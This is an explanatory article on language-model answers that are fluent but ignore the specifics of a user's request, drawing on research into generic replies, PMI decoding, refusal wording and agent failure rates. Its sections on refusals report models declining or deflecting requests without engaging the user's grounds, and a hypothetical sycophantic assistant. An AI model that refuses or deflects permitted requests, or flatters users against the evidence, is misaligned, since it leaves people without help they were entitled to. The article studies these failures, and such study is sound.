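# Language model answers that ignore the request: fluent, generic and unresponsive

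## What does it mean for an answer to ignore the request?

A context-ignoring response is a language model's answer that is fluent and on topic but would suit many other requests about as well as the one it answers. For example, a user writes that they have already restarted the router and that the laptop connects but the printer does not, and asks what to try next. The assistant replies with a numbered list telling the user to restart the router, check whether other devices can get online, make sure the device is in range and has the right password, update its software, and contact the internet provider if the problem persists.

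Every item is sound advice for somebody, but the first tells this user to repeat a step they have just reported, and the second asks for a test whose result is already in the message. That result is also the best clue available. Since the laptop gets online, the provider's line and most of the router work, so the fault is probably in the printer or its link to the network. Yet the list ends with a call to the provider. The answer also ignores the word "next" by starting the procedure over when the user wanted to continue from the steps already taken.

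An answer built on those details would be shorter and less tidy. It might tell the user to check the printer's screen to see which network it has joined, make the printer forget that network and rejoin, and check the frequency band, because many home printers work only on 2.4 GHz. The general list could still solve the problem, since printers do keep old passwords. Such answers are hard to fault partly because a long enough list will often contain the right step.

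The router exchange is invented, but a real one is similar. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) had 73 skin cancer patients practise caring for a surgical wound with a voice assistant that a researcher operated behind the scenes. They then gave seven language models the patients' 171 questions, each with the dialogue leading up to it. One patient, who had cleaned the counter with a spray and a paper towel, asked how the assistant knew it was clean. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that it did not know, and told the patient to wipe the counter down. The reference answer, which the team wrote with a medical professional, was that the counter should be clean because the patient had cleaned it.

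Bali and colleagues label this error "Ignored": the model treats as unknown something the conversation has already established. This label and a related one, "Unanswered", were rare in their data. The most common error for six of the seven models was wrong medical or procedural guidance. The split between labels is rough, because GPT-4o assigned them and people checked only its verdicts on whether a response contained any error. Every type of error still appeared in a second run on six models, three of them newer, even though the models had instructions to avoid the known errors.

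### A plain test

Would the same answer serve most other users who wrote on this topic? If it would, and the request contained details that should have changed the answer, the response is context-ignoring. One way to apply the test is to cover the user's message and try to guess it from the answer. The router list gives away that somebody had trouble getting a device onto a network, and very little else. (Information theory has a measure for this, the mutual information between request and answer.)

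An earlier version of this test comes from research on small talk. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) evaluated Meena, a chatbot built at Google, by asking crowd workers whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to what came before. If one person says "I love tennis" and the other says "That's nice", the reply makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer would be specific.

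The second question, whether a reply is specific, is needed because a generic reply can still be sensible. GenericBot, a program built to check this, answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a trained conversational model. They rated none of GenericBot's replies specific, against 39% of DialoGPT's.

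The router list is a harder case than "ok". It is long, organised and full of correct advice, and a rater who asks only whether it could plausibly follow the user's message would pass it. The comparison therefore has to be with other people who wrote about the same topic, here a device that will not connect, and not with everyone who has written to a chatbot. Specificity is still a matter of judgement. The crowd workers in the study by Adiwardana and colleagues agreed less often about specificity (66%) than about sense (76%). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored only 0.30 for specificity.

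A general answer is sometimes the right one. If the user had written only "my printer won't connect, help", the list would have been a reasonable reply. An answer can also leave out details that don't affect the fix, such as the printer having been a birthday present. And a short factual answer can be the same for everyone who asks the question without being generic in the sense used here. "Paris" answers everyone who asks for the capital of France, but it wouldn't help most people who write to the model about France.

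An answer can only ignore information that the model could have used. In the wound-care study, 67 of the 160 questions that needed a response depended on facts about the patient's situation that the written procedure could not supply, such as "Is this the tape?" from somebody holding up an object to an assistant without a camera. The expert answer described what the tape looks like so that the patient could check. That answer responds to the question, even though it would suit any patient who was unsure about the tape. A model that replies "yes, that is the tape" is inventing a detail, which is a different mistake from ignoring the request.

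Sometimes the pattern is visible only across many answers. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice that four models wrote for 11,565 posts on an online advice forum with the highest-scoring human reply to each. The models used therapy vocabulary ("boundaries", "healing") more than people did, and they used it on nearly every topic, while people used it mainly on some. The coefficient of variation (the spread across topics divided by the average) was 0.99 for the human replies and 0.39 for the models. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top human reply called it abuse and told her to leave. The model's reply asked whether she had tried an open conversation about her feelings, a question that would fit almost any post about a relationship. A forum's favourite reply is not always the best advice, and the paper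 allows that other standards might judge the models differently, but the relevant finding here is how evenly the models used the vocabulary, which does not depend on who gave the better advice.

### The prompt and the request

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the system instructions a company puts before the conversation, earlier turns, documents, and the user's latest message. The request is what the user asks for in that prompt, including the details that make the case specific. Usage in the field is looser. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, counts "prompt" itself among the terms people understand poorly.

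In the router example, the prompt and the request are nearly the same. In a printer maker's support assistant they would differ, since the prompt might hold pages of house rules and a product manual while the request is still two sentences long. An answer can therefore draw heavily on the prompt and miss the request entirely. Bali and colleagues' "Unanswered" label covers such a case. A patient who was supposed to pat the wound dry with gauze had apparently confused the gauze with the non-stick dressing, and began, "This is the non". GPT-4o-mini replied with the current step, which was to use the new gauze pad, pat gently and avoid rubbing. All of this was correct and came from the conversation, but the patient needed to know which item was which. The expert answer explained that the dressing has its brand name written on it.

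Requests also come in many grammatical forms, and few of them spell everything out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), a linguistic study of how people word their requests to models, finds that commands and plain questions are about equally common among direct requests. People also ask indirectly, with a question that is really a request to do a task, or in a fragment as short as "to English". The router user said that they had already restarted the router, and any human helper would understand not to suggest it again, even though the user never wrote "do not tell me to restart the router". A list of failures in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which concerns AI agents doing accounting work, has separate entries for ignoring a stated requirement, such as a time period or a business segment, and for missing an implicit instruction, which is where the advice to restart the router belongs.

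### How a model learns to answer

Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to help a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes about the calendar.

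Next, in instruction fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-word training on examples that pair an instruction with a good answer, and the model learns the question-and-answer format.

Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a model of their choices, prefer. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which human annotators or another language model have marked one as preferred and the other as rejected. Lambert describes this stage as acting on whole answers, whereas instruction fine-tuning acts word by word, and as largely a matter of style. After all the stages of training, a model given the same opening about 2006 replies in two sentences with the president's name and dates of office.

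Since people cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, developers often train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would like that answer to that prompt. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. (Some methods learn from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and a newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Advice about a printer rarely allows such a check.)

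A judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that score one answer at a time, choose between two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. Developers use judges to evaluate finished models, and also to supply rewards and label data during training. If a judge favors tidy general lists, a model can learn to produce them in training, and an evaluation that uses the same judge can miss the problem.

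### Names for parts of the problem

"Context-ignoring response" is a description, not an established term. Researchers have studied parts of the problem under various names, which do not all refer to the same thing.

Some definitions rely on the user's reaction. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched real conversations with ChatGPT for signs of satisfaction and complaint. One of their complaint labels, "Ignored", applies when the user implies that the model overlooked the query or did not address their goal at all. Because the label depends on what the user typed next, it misses anyone who gave up without replying.

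Other names come from puzzles and logic problems that resemble famous ones. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, use "reasoning rigidity" and "instruction overriding" for models that replace a stated condition with a familiar one. In one of their examples, the prompt says that a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, but the model treats the infertility as temporary and works out the well-known Fibonacci sequence of growing rabbit numbers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses "semantic inertia" for falling back on a preset line of solution, as when a question asks how many kinds of animal live on a farm and the model counts the individual animals. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) uses "semantic override" for a narrower case, in which the prompt redefines a logical operator and the model keeps using the ordinary meaning. Most of these are near-miss answers,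 or good answers to a closely related request that the user did not make. Like the router list, they neglect a detail of the request, but they are usually quite specific, as with the Fibonacci sequence, which would not answer most other puzzles.

The remaining names come from work on scoring answers. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split a reward model's score into a part that depends on the prompt and a "prompt-free reward" that depends only on the answer. *Poolwise* (2026) uses a prompt swap, scoring the same answer under a different prompt, and calls the drop in score under an unrelated prompt the "mismatch penalty". A reward model that gave the router list the same score under a question about baking bread would show no penalty.

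## Is ignoring the request a separate kind of failure?

Ignoring the request is a separate failure because it can occur in an answer that has no other fault. The router list is accurate, polite and well organised, and it would have been a good answer to a user who had given less detail. In practice, other failures often occur with it, so it helps to look at each one separately, using the same example of a user whose laptop gets online but whose printer does not.

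### Four other ways to go wrong

Suppose the user had asked for fewer than fifty words, and the assistant used two hundred to explain how to make the printer forget the network and rejoin it. That answer would break the length limit but still address the problem. A fifteen-word answer such as "Restart your router, check your other devices, and contact your provider if the problem continues" would meet the limit but be no more useful than the full list was.

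An answer can also respond to the request but get the facts wrong. The assistant might notice that only the printer fails, suspect the frequency band, and tell the user to switch off 2.4 GHz because printers need 5 GHz. This advice reverses the bands and would probably make things worse, but it is based on what the user reported.

A refusal ("I can't help with network settings") also leaves the user without a fix, but the user knows right away to look elsewhere. The router list looks like help, so the user may spend ten minutes on it before finding out that it doesn't address the problem.

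Sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear, is harder to separate from ignoring the request. Suppose this user had added that the router must be broken and that they were about to buy a new one. A sycophantic assistant would agree and recommend some routers, ignoring the working laptop, which is evidence against the user's opinion. The failures still differ because a sycophantic answer changes with the user's opinion, whereas the generic router list would stay the same whatever the user believed.

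### Three forms

The generic answer would suit almost anyone who asked about the topic. Here it would be advice to check the range, the password and the software, with no mention of printers.

A near-miss answer solves a neighbouring problem instead. Many people complain that their laptop shows a connected printer as "offline", and the usual advice is to clear the print queue and reinstall the driver. That advice is specific and often works. But this user's printer has not joined the network at all, so a new driver would have nothing to reach. (A later section takes up near misses on familiar puzzles.)

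The third form answers the right question but ignores facts that the user supplied. Suppose a user says that their printer won't connect and that they have already restarted the router. The model replies, "Printers often lose their network settings. Restart the router, then run the printer's wireless setup again." This is reasonable advice for a printer that won't connect, and the second step may well fix it, but the user has already said that they did the first.

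Of the three forms, the generic answer best fits the definition of a context-ignoring response because it suits the most other requests. A near miss suits fewer, and an answer that drops one fact may suit only people who have this exact problem and have not yet tried a restart. Real answers also mix the forms. The original router list, for example, is generic and also drops two facts.

### The "I don't know" problem

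About a decade ago, researchers noticed chatbots that gave little but generic answers. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles to read one line and write the next. Given "what is your name?", the network ranked "I don't know." first, followed by "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." Given "How old are you?", it again ranked "I don't know." first. Its lists of candidate replies also included "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five", so the network could produce responsive replies but ranked them below generic ones.

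The ranking followed from the training goal. A network of this kind learns to give a high probability to whatever reply actually followed each line, and in use the program looks for the most probable reply. This favors safe replies because they are worded the same way every time. Suppose someone asks 1,000 film characters for their names. Twenty say "I don't know", and the other 980 give names, with no single reply occurring more than five times. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would still rank "I don't know" first, at 2%, because the other 98% is spread over at least 196 different replies.

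Generic answers also start out more likely because they are common everywhere. In the subtitle data, 0.45% of all sentences contained "I don't know", which is a high share for such a varied collection.

None of this applies directly to a current assistant, which usually picks its words partly at random and has also gone through preference training. The router list is also much more elaborate than "I don't know". But both are wordings that fit many situations, while the good answers vary with the situation.

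### Measuring how much a reply depends on the message

The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed was to ask how much more probable a reply becomes once the message is known. For a message x and a reply y, the measure is called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x; y) = log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

Here p(y|x) is the probability of the reply after this message, and p(y) is its probability averaged over all messages. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, it works like this:

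| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.02 | 0.018 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Specific | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 400 | 6.0 |

A program that picks the most probable reply chooses the generic one, which is five times as likely as the specific one, but the specific reply has a much higher PMI. By Bayes' theorem, p(y|x)/p(y) equals p(x|y)/p(x), so the ratio also quantifies the test of covering the user's message and guessing it from the answer. Someone who sees only the generic reply should think this message 1.11 times as likely as before, while someone who sees only the specific reply should think it 400 times as likely.

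Li and colleagues changed only how the program chose among replies, not how it was trained. One version scored each reply by log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), where λ sets the size of the penalty for being generic. At λ = 0 this is ordinary likelihood, and at λ = 1 it is PMI. In the example above, the specific reply scores highest once λ exceeds about 0.21.

The penalty had a side effect. Ordinary grammatical wording is part of what makes a sentence probable, so the program began to prefer ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues then applied the penalty to the first few words only, since those largely settle how the rest of the sentence goes. On film dialogue, the number of different word pairs in the output, divided by the number of words, rose nearly fivefold, from 0.0136 to 0.066. (Their other version reranks finished replies, and it belongs with the methods that need no retraining.)

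A reply can have a high PMI and still be bad. The mistaken advice to switch off 2.4 GHz would score well, because it makes sense mainly as a reply to somebody whose printer fails while other devices work, and the formula doesn't measure truth. Some very odd replies will also score well, because PMI depends on how much the message raises a reply's probability, not on how likely the reply is. A reply with a probability of 0.00004 after this message and 0.0000001 after any message also has a ratio of 400 and a PMI of 6.0, although it is a hundred times less likely to follow the message than the specific reply in the table.

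The opposite error affects short, common replies. Since p(y|x) can't exceed 1, no reply can score above log [1/p(y)]. If "yes" makes up 1.8% of all replies, it can score at most 4.0, below the 6.0 in the table, even when "yes" is the right answer.

The choice of "any message" matters even more for long answers. Suppose an assistant gives the router list in one in a million of all conversations and one in a thousand conversations about devices that won't connect, and the chance after this user's message is also one in a thousand. The list has a PMI of 6.9 when measured against all conversations, which makes it look highly specific. Its PMI is zero when measured against conversations on the same topic, and this result is the useful one because it reflects that the user's details had no effect on the chance of getting this answer.

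### Informativeness as a rule of conversation

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he set out what they expect as a group of maxims. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, applied these maxims to chatbots, using the example question "What color is grass?" The reply "I don't know" breaks the maxim of quantity (be informative), "Grass is purple" breaks quality (be truthful), "I like pizza" breaks relation (be relevant), and "is green grass usually" breaks manner (be clear and orderly).

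Under this scheme, the mistaken advice about frequency bands is a failure of quality, and the near miss is a failure of relation. The generic answer and the answer that drops facts fall mostly under quantity. That maxim covers saying too much as well as too little, and the router list fails in both ways because it has many steps but very little information that this user lacked. Grice's account also explains why the user didn't have to rule out a restart explicitly, because a cooperative listener assumes that they mentioned restarting for a reason.

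Khayrallah and Sedoc used the maxim of quantity to test chatbots. They trained small chatbots on practice dialogues for learners of English, then compared each one's score for "I don't know." with its score for the real reply from its training data. The first chatbot scored "I don't know." higher for 71.5% of the prompts.

Earlier researchers had blamed the data, because some replies follow many different prompts. Filtering out such exchanges before training helped only a little, and the model still preferred "I don't know." 62.1% of the time. Keeping the unfiltered data but adjusting training settings, such as vocabulary size and the techniques that prevent overfitting, reduced the figure to 4.7%. Training for likelihood therefore encourages safe replies but does not make them inevitable.

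### Is it just low quality?

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the failure needs its own name. They could argue that unhelpful answers are simply bad answers, and that developers already try to reduce the number of those.

If "quality" means how well the text is written, the objection fails, because polish and responsiveness can vary independently. Khayrallah and Sedoc had crowd workers rate replies to 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Their first model nearly matched human replies on fluency (4.8 against 4.9) but scored lower on coherence (3.5 against 4.6) and interestingness (2.6 against 4.0). Tuning the training settings raised its coherence to 3.8 without changing its fluency. The model that combined filtered data with tuning was the most interesting of the four models, at 3.3, and the least coherent, at 3.1.

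These ratings come from small chatbots and single exchanges, and neither coherence nor interestingness is quite the same as responding to a request. They establish that fluent writing can lack these qualities, but not how often this happens in current assistants. A carelessly written answer can also be better than a fluent one. For example, "printer prob cant see 5ghz, make it forget wifi + rejoin on 2.4" is a better answer than the router list.

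The sceptic might reply that quality should always be judged relative to the request. A response that ignores context is then a low-quality answer, and the disagreement is mostly about words. The separate name is still useful because the fault can only be found by comparing the answer with the request. A developer who checks the router list's facts or tidies its prose will find nothing to fix.

### When a general answer is right

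A vague request limits how specific any answer can be, and PMI quantifies that limit. PMI is symmetric between request and answer, so no answer can score above log [1/p(x)], where p(x) is the share of people who send that message. If one in ten people with a printer problem writes "my printer won't connect, help", no answer to that message can score above 2.3 within that group. A low score counts against an answer only when the request allowed a higher one. The assistant can also respond to a vague request with a question, such as which devices still connect.

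A justified refusal may also be much the same for everyone, since nobody needs a personalised explanation of why an assistant won't give instructions for hurting people. But an assistant can be right to refuse and still ignore what the user wrote when wording the refusal, and several studies of refusals measure the decision and the wording separately.

### Stock refusals, deflections and engaged refusals

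Suppose the router user had said the network was a neighbour's and asked how to connect the printer to it without the password. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a stock refusal. A page of tips on choosing strong passwords is a deflection, because it covers a related subject without meeting the request. In an engaged refusal, the model would decline to help get round the password and add that the printer can probably connect to the laptop by cable.

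Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, built this difference into a grading scale. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts, some harmless and some about sex, hate, violence or self-harm, and sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. They graded each response's relevance separately from its harmfulness. A refusal earned the top grade for relevance if it gave reasons clearly tied to the prompt and offered a safe alternative. The bottom grade covered answers on an unrelated subject and generic refusals that failed to acknowledge the purpose of the prompt.

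Only 2.3% of responses received the bottom grade for relevance. Among responses that were less harmful than their prompts, the share was 3.4%, mainly because of generic refusals. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover a range of harms, so neither figure shows how often irrelevant responses occur in ordinary use. Relevance also doesn't guarantee a good answer, since all eight responses that were more harmful than an already harmful prompt got the top grade for relevance.

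Generic refusals were once far more common in some models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by wording. Across all the models, 23% of refusals gave no reason. For GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the study, the share was 92%, and its refusals often followed a template. A refusal that gives a reason can still be generic, and one of the study's labels, "statement of principle", is for moral platitudes that the model has not adapted to the user's query.

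Their most useful distinction is between offering help and giving it. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it gave some alternative information or guidance in the refusal itself (a refusal could do both). Any such alternative earned the second label, so a standard list of helplines counted the same as advice fitted to the person. A language model applied the labels, and it agreed only moderately with people on the second.

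Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) give deflection its own category in *Blind Refusal*. They generated 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, and an impartial person would call most of the rules unjust, absurd or wrongly applied. In one illustration, a city makes residents sort recycling into five categories although all of it goes to the same landfill. A "hard refusal" declines without addressing the user's specific situation. A "deflection" has substantial content, such as sympathy, general information or a pointer to legal channels, but the user still can't do what they asked. If a resident asked how to avoid the sorting and got an essay on the benefits of recycling, that would be a deflection.

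Across 18 model configurations, the models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases where a user wanted to break an indefensible rule. Whether they should have helped is a moral question, and a refusal doesn't ignore context merely because the user had a good reason for asking. A second label is better evidence of whether the models ignored context. It records whether the response considered the user's grounds for breaking the rule, and sympathy such as "I understand this is frustrating" did not count. By this measure, 56.5% of the refusals and deflections engaged with the user's grounds.

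The remaining 43.5% are closer to the failure discussed here. The true share is probably larger, because human reviewers found that the judge overcounted engagement, while its "no engagement" verdicts were right 96% of the time.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

A developer that wants its models to respond to the request has to decide how far they should look beyond the wording. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions, so that they can use judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation.

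In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that a model which follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails in cases that users did not foresee. It also argues that a model which privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. The first warning covers an assistant that suggests another restart because the user did not rule it out. The second is relevant to some near misses, where the assistant in effect answers a question it treats as more likely than the one the user asked. According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

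A new part of the Spec covers memories, earlier conversations and files. The German trade site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), quotes its rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". An answer that congratulated the user because the printer was a birthday present would use more of the prompt than the router list does, but would be no more helpful. Under the same part, models should keep what the user said separate from what they have inferred, and never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. A separate default applies to the sycophantic router answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that they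 want to hear it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. In one example, described by KIberblick, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. Few people would disagree with that. It is harder to say whether an assistant that reads "I've already restarted the router" should trust that the user did it properly, or ask.

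## How often do models ignore what they were asked in ordinary use?

Published figures range from less than 1% of messages in ordinary chat to 15% of replies from AI agents, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A direct count would require people to read a random sample of everyday conversations with current assistants and mark the responses that ignore context. The closest measurements come from studies with other aims, some of which use older models or artificial tasks, and several of which count other faults too.

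### Replies that do not answer the request

*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (October 2026) gives the most direct figure for recent models. It studied agents, which are models that work in several steps with tools such as search. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each worked on four projects for a requester, and 73 of their 480 replies (15%) did not answer the request.

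Other faults were more common. The study counts 258 replies (54%) as failures of some kind, and 222 of those contained a question that the requester could not answer. The overall failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5, but it covers every kind of fault, so it doesn't show which model left the most requests unanswered.

Replies failed 70% of the time after three or more rounds of tool use, compared with 48% with no tool use and 40% after one or two rounds. An agent may lose track of the request as it works, or it may start asking about things that only it has seen. The overall rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The 15% figure also comes from only four projects, and an agent can leave a request unanswered without giving a generic answer, for instance by reporting on a different part of the job.

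*MonitrLLM* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. It pairs transcripts with users' satisfaction ratings and their notes on how things turned out, and it found failures in 45 of 194 conversations (23%). In some of these, the model answered a different question from the one the user intended, and the user had to restate constraints or redirect it over several turns. This happened in at most 23% of conversations, and probably far fewer, because the 45 also include conversations that had factual errors or never produced a usable result.

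Users were less satisfied when repeated attempts led nowhere (mean rating 2.60) than when the conversation contained factual errors (3.57). Conversations without a failure averaged 4.54. Most failures were recognisable only when the transcript was read with the user's note, because an answer can look plausible and still miss what the user was trying to do. Researchers with only chat logs will therefore overlook many of them.

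### Complaints in real conversations

Shi and colleagues studied chat logs of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, which contained 628,467 utterances. GPT-4 marked 27,711 of the utterances (4.4%) as expressing dissatisfaction. People then labelled what users complained about in a sample of 50 conversations, and 3.86% of their complaint labels were "Ignored". The published percentages are consistent with 16 "Ignored" labels out of 415. At least two people read each conversation, so some of the 16 may refer to the same message.

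Multiplying the two shares gives a first estimate:

0.044 × 0.0386 ≈ 0.0017

The "Ignored" category therefore makes up 0.17% of utterances, or about one in 590. This figure is too low because GPT-4 missed many complaints. In a sample of 50 conversations, it found only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages, and 83.3% of those it marked were correct. Multiplying the measured dissatisfaction rate of 4.4% by 0.833 and dividing by 0.484 gives a corrected rate of 7.6%. The first message in a conversation can't be a complaint about an answer, and leaving those messages out raises the rate to 9.9%. "Ignored" then makes up about 0.4% of follow-up messages. This correction is rough, since both error rates come from the same 50 conversations.

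Even 0.4% is probably an undercount. A user who receives the router list may not know enough to notice that it skipped the best clue. Others ask again, and 50.4% of all complaint labels were "Revision", which covers users who request a new version or keep asking similar questions. Another 5.5% were "Insufficient detail". If all of those complaints were about ignored requests, the share would rise from 0.4% to about 6%. The true figure for complaints should be between the two but closer to 0.4%, because most people who want a revision have some other reason.

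Users may also leave without complaining. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied programming conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Shi and colleagues also used. They treated each internet address as one user. Of the 144 users who expected the assistant to read a web page, 26 did so again in another conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for a picture or other non-text output tried again. The assistant could do neither, but it could answer as if it had read a page, whereas a missing picture was obvious. The users who asked for non-text output may have learned what the assistant could do, or they may have stopped using it, in which case the logs underrepresent the users it failed most visibly.

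Counting complaints can also overstate how often models ignore requests. Some users feel ignored even though they never mentioned the detail that mattered, and the label "Ignored" covers any answer that missed the user's goal, including those where the model tried to meet it and failed. The collection that Shi and colleagues used also leaves out conversations that ended after a single answer, presumably including many where users got what they wanted. Even trained readers agreed only moderately on which messages expressed dissatisfaction, with a chance-corrected score of 0.54.

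All these figures are old. The WildChat conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the complaint rate may not apply to current models.

### A shared template for sympathy

Research on emotional support reports much higher percentages, but they don't measure how often models ignore requests. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided replies to people in distress into ten "tactics", such as validating feelings, giving advice or restating what the person had said, and then looked for a common order in which the tactics appeared.

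The short version of their template begins with an optional expression of feeling ("I'm so sorry to hear that"). It continues with any mix of restating the person's situation and validating their feelings, then an optional word of encouragement or emotion, and ends with any mix of advice, information and more restating. A longer version adds more rounds of comfort and advice. The table gives the share of replies that matched each version.

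| Writer | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|
| **First study, 101 posts** | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% |
| People with a psychology background | 61% | 40% |
| **Second study, 1,000 posts** | | |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% |
| Forum users | 12% | 6% |

The second study is the fairer test because the researchers fitted the template to replies from the first study. The template's short version typically covers about half of a reply that matches it, while the long version covers 81% to 92% of a matching model reply.

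The human comparison depends heavily on which humans write the replies. In the second study they were forum users, and 68% of them shared an experience of their own. The template has no place for personal experience, so a comment that opens with the writer's own divorce doesn't match it. Only 17% of the paid writers in the first study told personal stories, and their replies matched the template five times as often as the forum users' did. Part of the gap between models and forum users therefore arises because models have no personal experiences to share.

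Raters in the first study found the three models' templated replies more empathetic than the human writers' replies, giving the models average scores between 4.14 and 4.20 and the humans 3.71. A user who receives a templated reply may have no complaint, which is another reason complaint rates and measures of sameness can differ so much.

A shared template is weak evidence that a reply ignored the person. Doctors' letters also follow a standard order of complaint, findings and treatment, even when every detail is specific to one patient. In the second study, between 95% and almost 100% of each model's replies restated something the person had written. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn against concluding that the models gave everyone the same message, but they also argue that using one template for every situation implies some insensitivity to context.

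One example shows how both can be true. Someone had written about getting so angry over a video game that they harmed themselves. GPT-4 Turbo's reply opened by naming the game, the rage and the harm, so that part was specific to this person. It then listed six strategies: limits on playing time, mindfulness, exercise, positive self-talk, support from someone trusted, and professional help. Apart from a few mentions of gaming, the list would suit almost anyone with a temper. A reader who hadn't seen the post could guess what it said from the first two sentences but not from the advice, yet both parts match the template.

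### Boilerplate and substitute tasks

Generic answers also occur in data analysis. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, give the example "The data shows some increase over time with slight fluctuations", which is true of almost any dataset. They built 1,420 problems from published analyses and had GPT-4o play the user. They gave it the code behind the correct answer so that it could respond to a model's questions. They list boilerplate among eight recurring kinds of failure.

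A broader measure in the same study counts conversations in which GPT-4o judged that the model had failed to follow a direct instruction or had done something unintended. GPT-4o flagged 27% to 61% of conversations, depending on the model and the software around it. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but GPT-4o flagged 31% of its conversations with the same software. For GPT-5's chat version, the figure was 29% or 36%, depending on the software. These are not rates of ignored requests, because they rely on GPT-4o's judgment and could include conversations where the model only added a calculation that nobody wanted. They may also miss boilerplate, since a vague answer doesn't necessarily break an instruction.

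There is evidence of this problem in feedback on documents, but no figure for how often it occurs. Dutta and colleagues describe a 2024 evaluation by Goldberg and colleagues of an assistant that checked scientific papers against a conference's checklist. The model tended to repeat generic advice under each checklist question instead of commenting on the paper.

A test of models for company chatbots found even larger numbers, but they are weak evidence of how often models ignore requests. In *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), researchers at the chatbot company Yellow.ai gave each of 13 models 600 business queries along with detailed house rules. Each model broke instructions between 660 times (GPT-5) and 1,330 times (Gemini 2.0 Flash), or 1.1 to 2.2 times per query. The rules covered tone, format and procedure as well as subject matter, and one answer could break several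 of them.

Sometimes the model does a different task from the one the user set, which O'Brien and colleagues call funnelling. One user asked for 56^79 times 9206 and received a Python program that would calculate it. In 44 of 85 conversations (52%) where users treated the assistant as a calculator, the model was the first to bring up Python, usually instead of answering directly. Some users objected, and one wrote that they had wanted "just a normal math question". The researchers found these cases with a simple text search, so the count is approximate. They also left out users who seemed content with a program, so the model probably made this substitution more than 52% of the time, though a program the user accepts is not really a failure.

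This assistant could not run code, and a script was arguably more useful than a guess at a number with well over a hundred digits. Current assistants can often run the script themselves, so they should now be less likely to give a script in place of the answer. Another case from the same logs is harder to justify. A user working on a web scraper typed "clear this page", apparently to reset the chat, and the model explained how to clear the output in IPython, a programming tool the user had not mentioned.

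### Details and preferences from earlier turns

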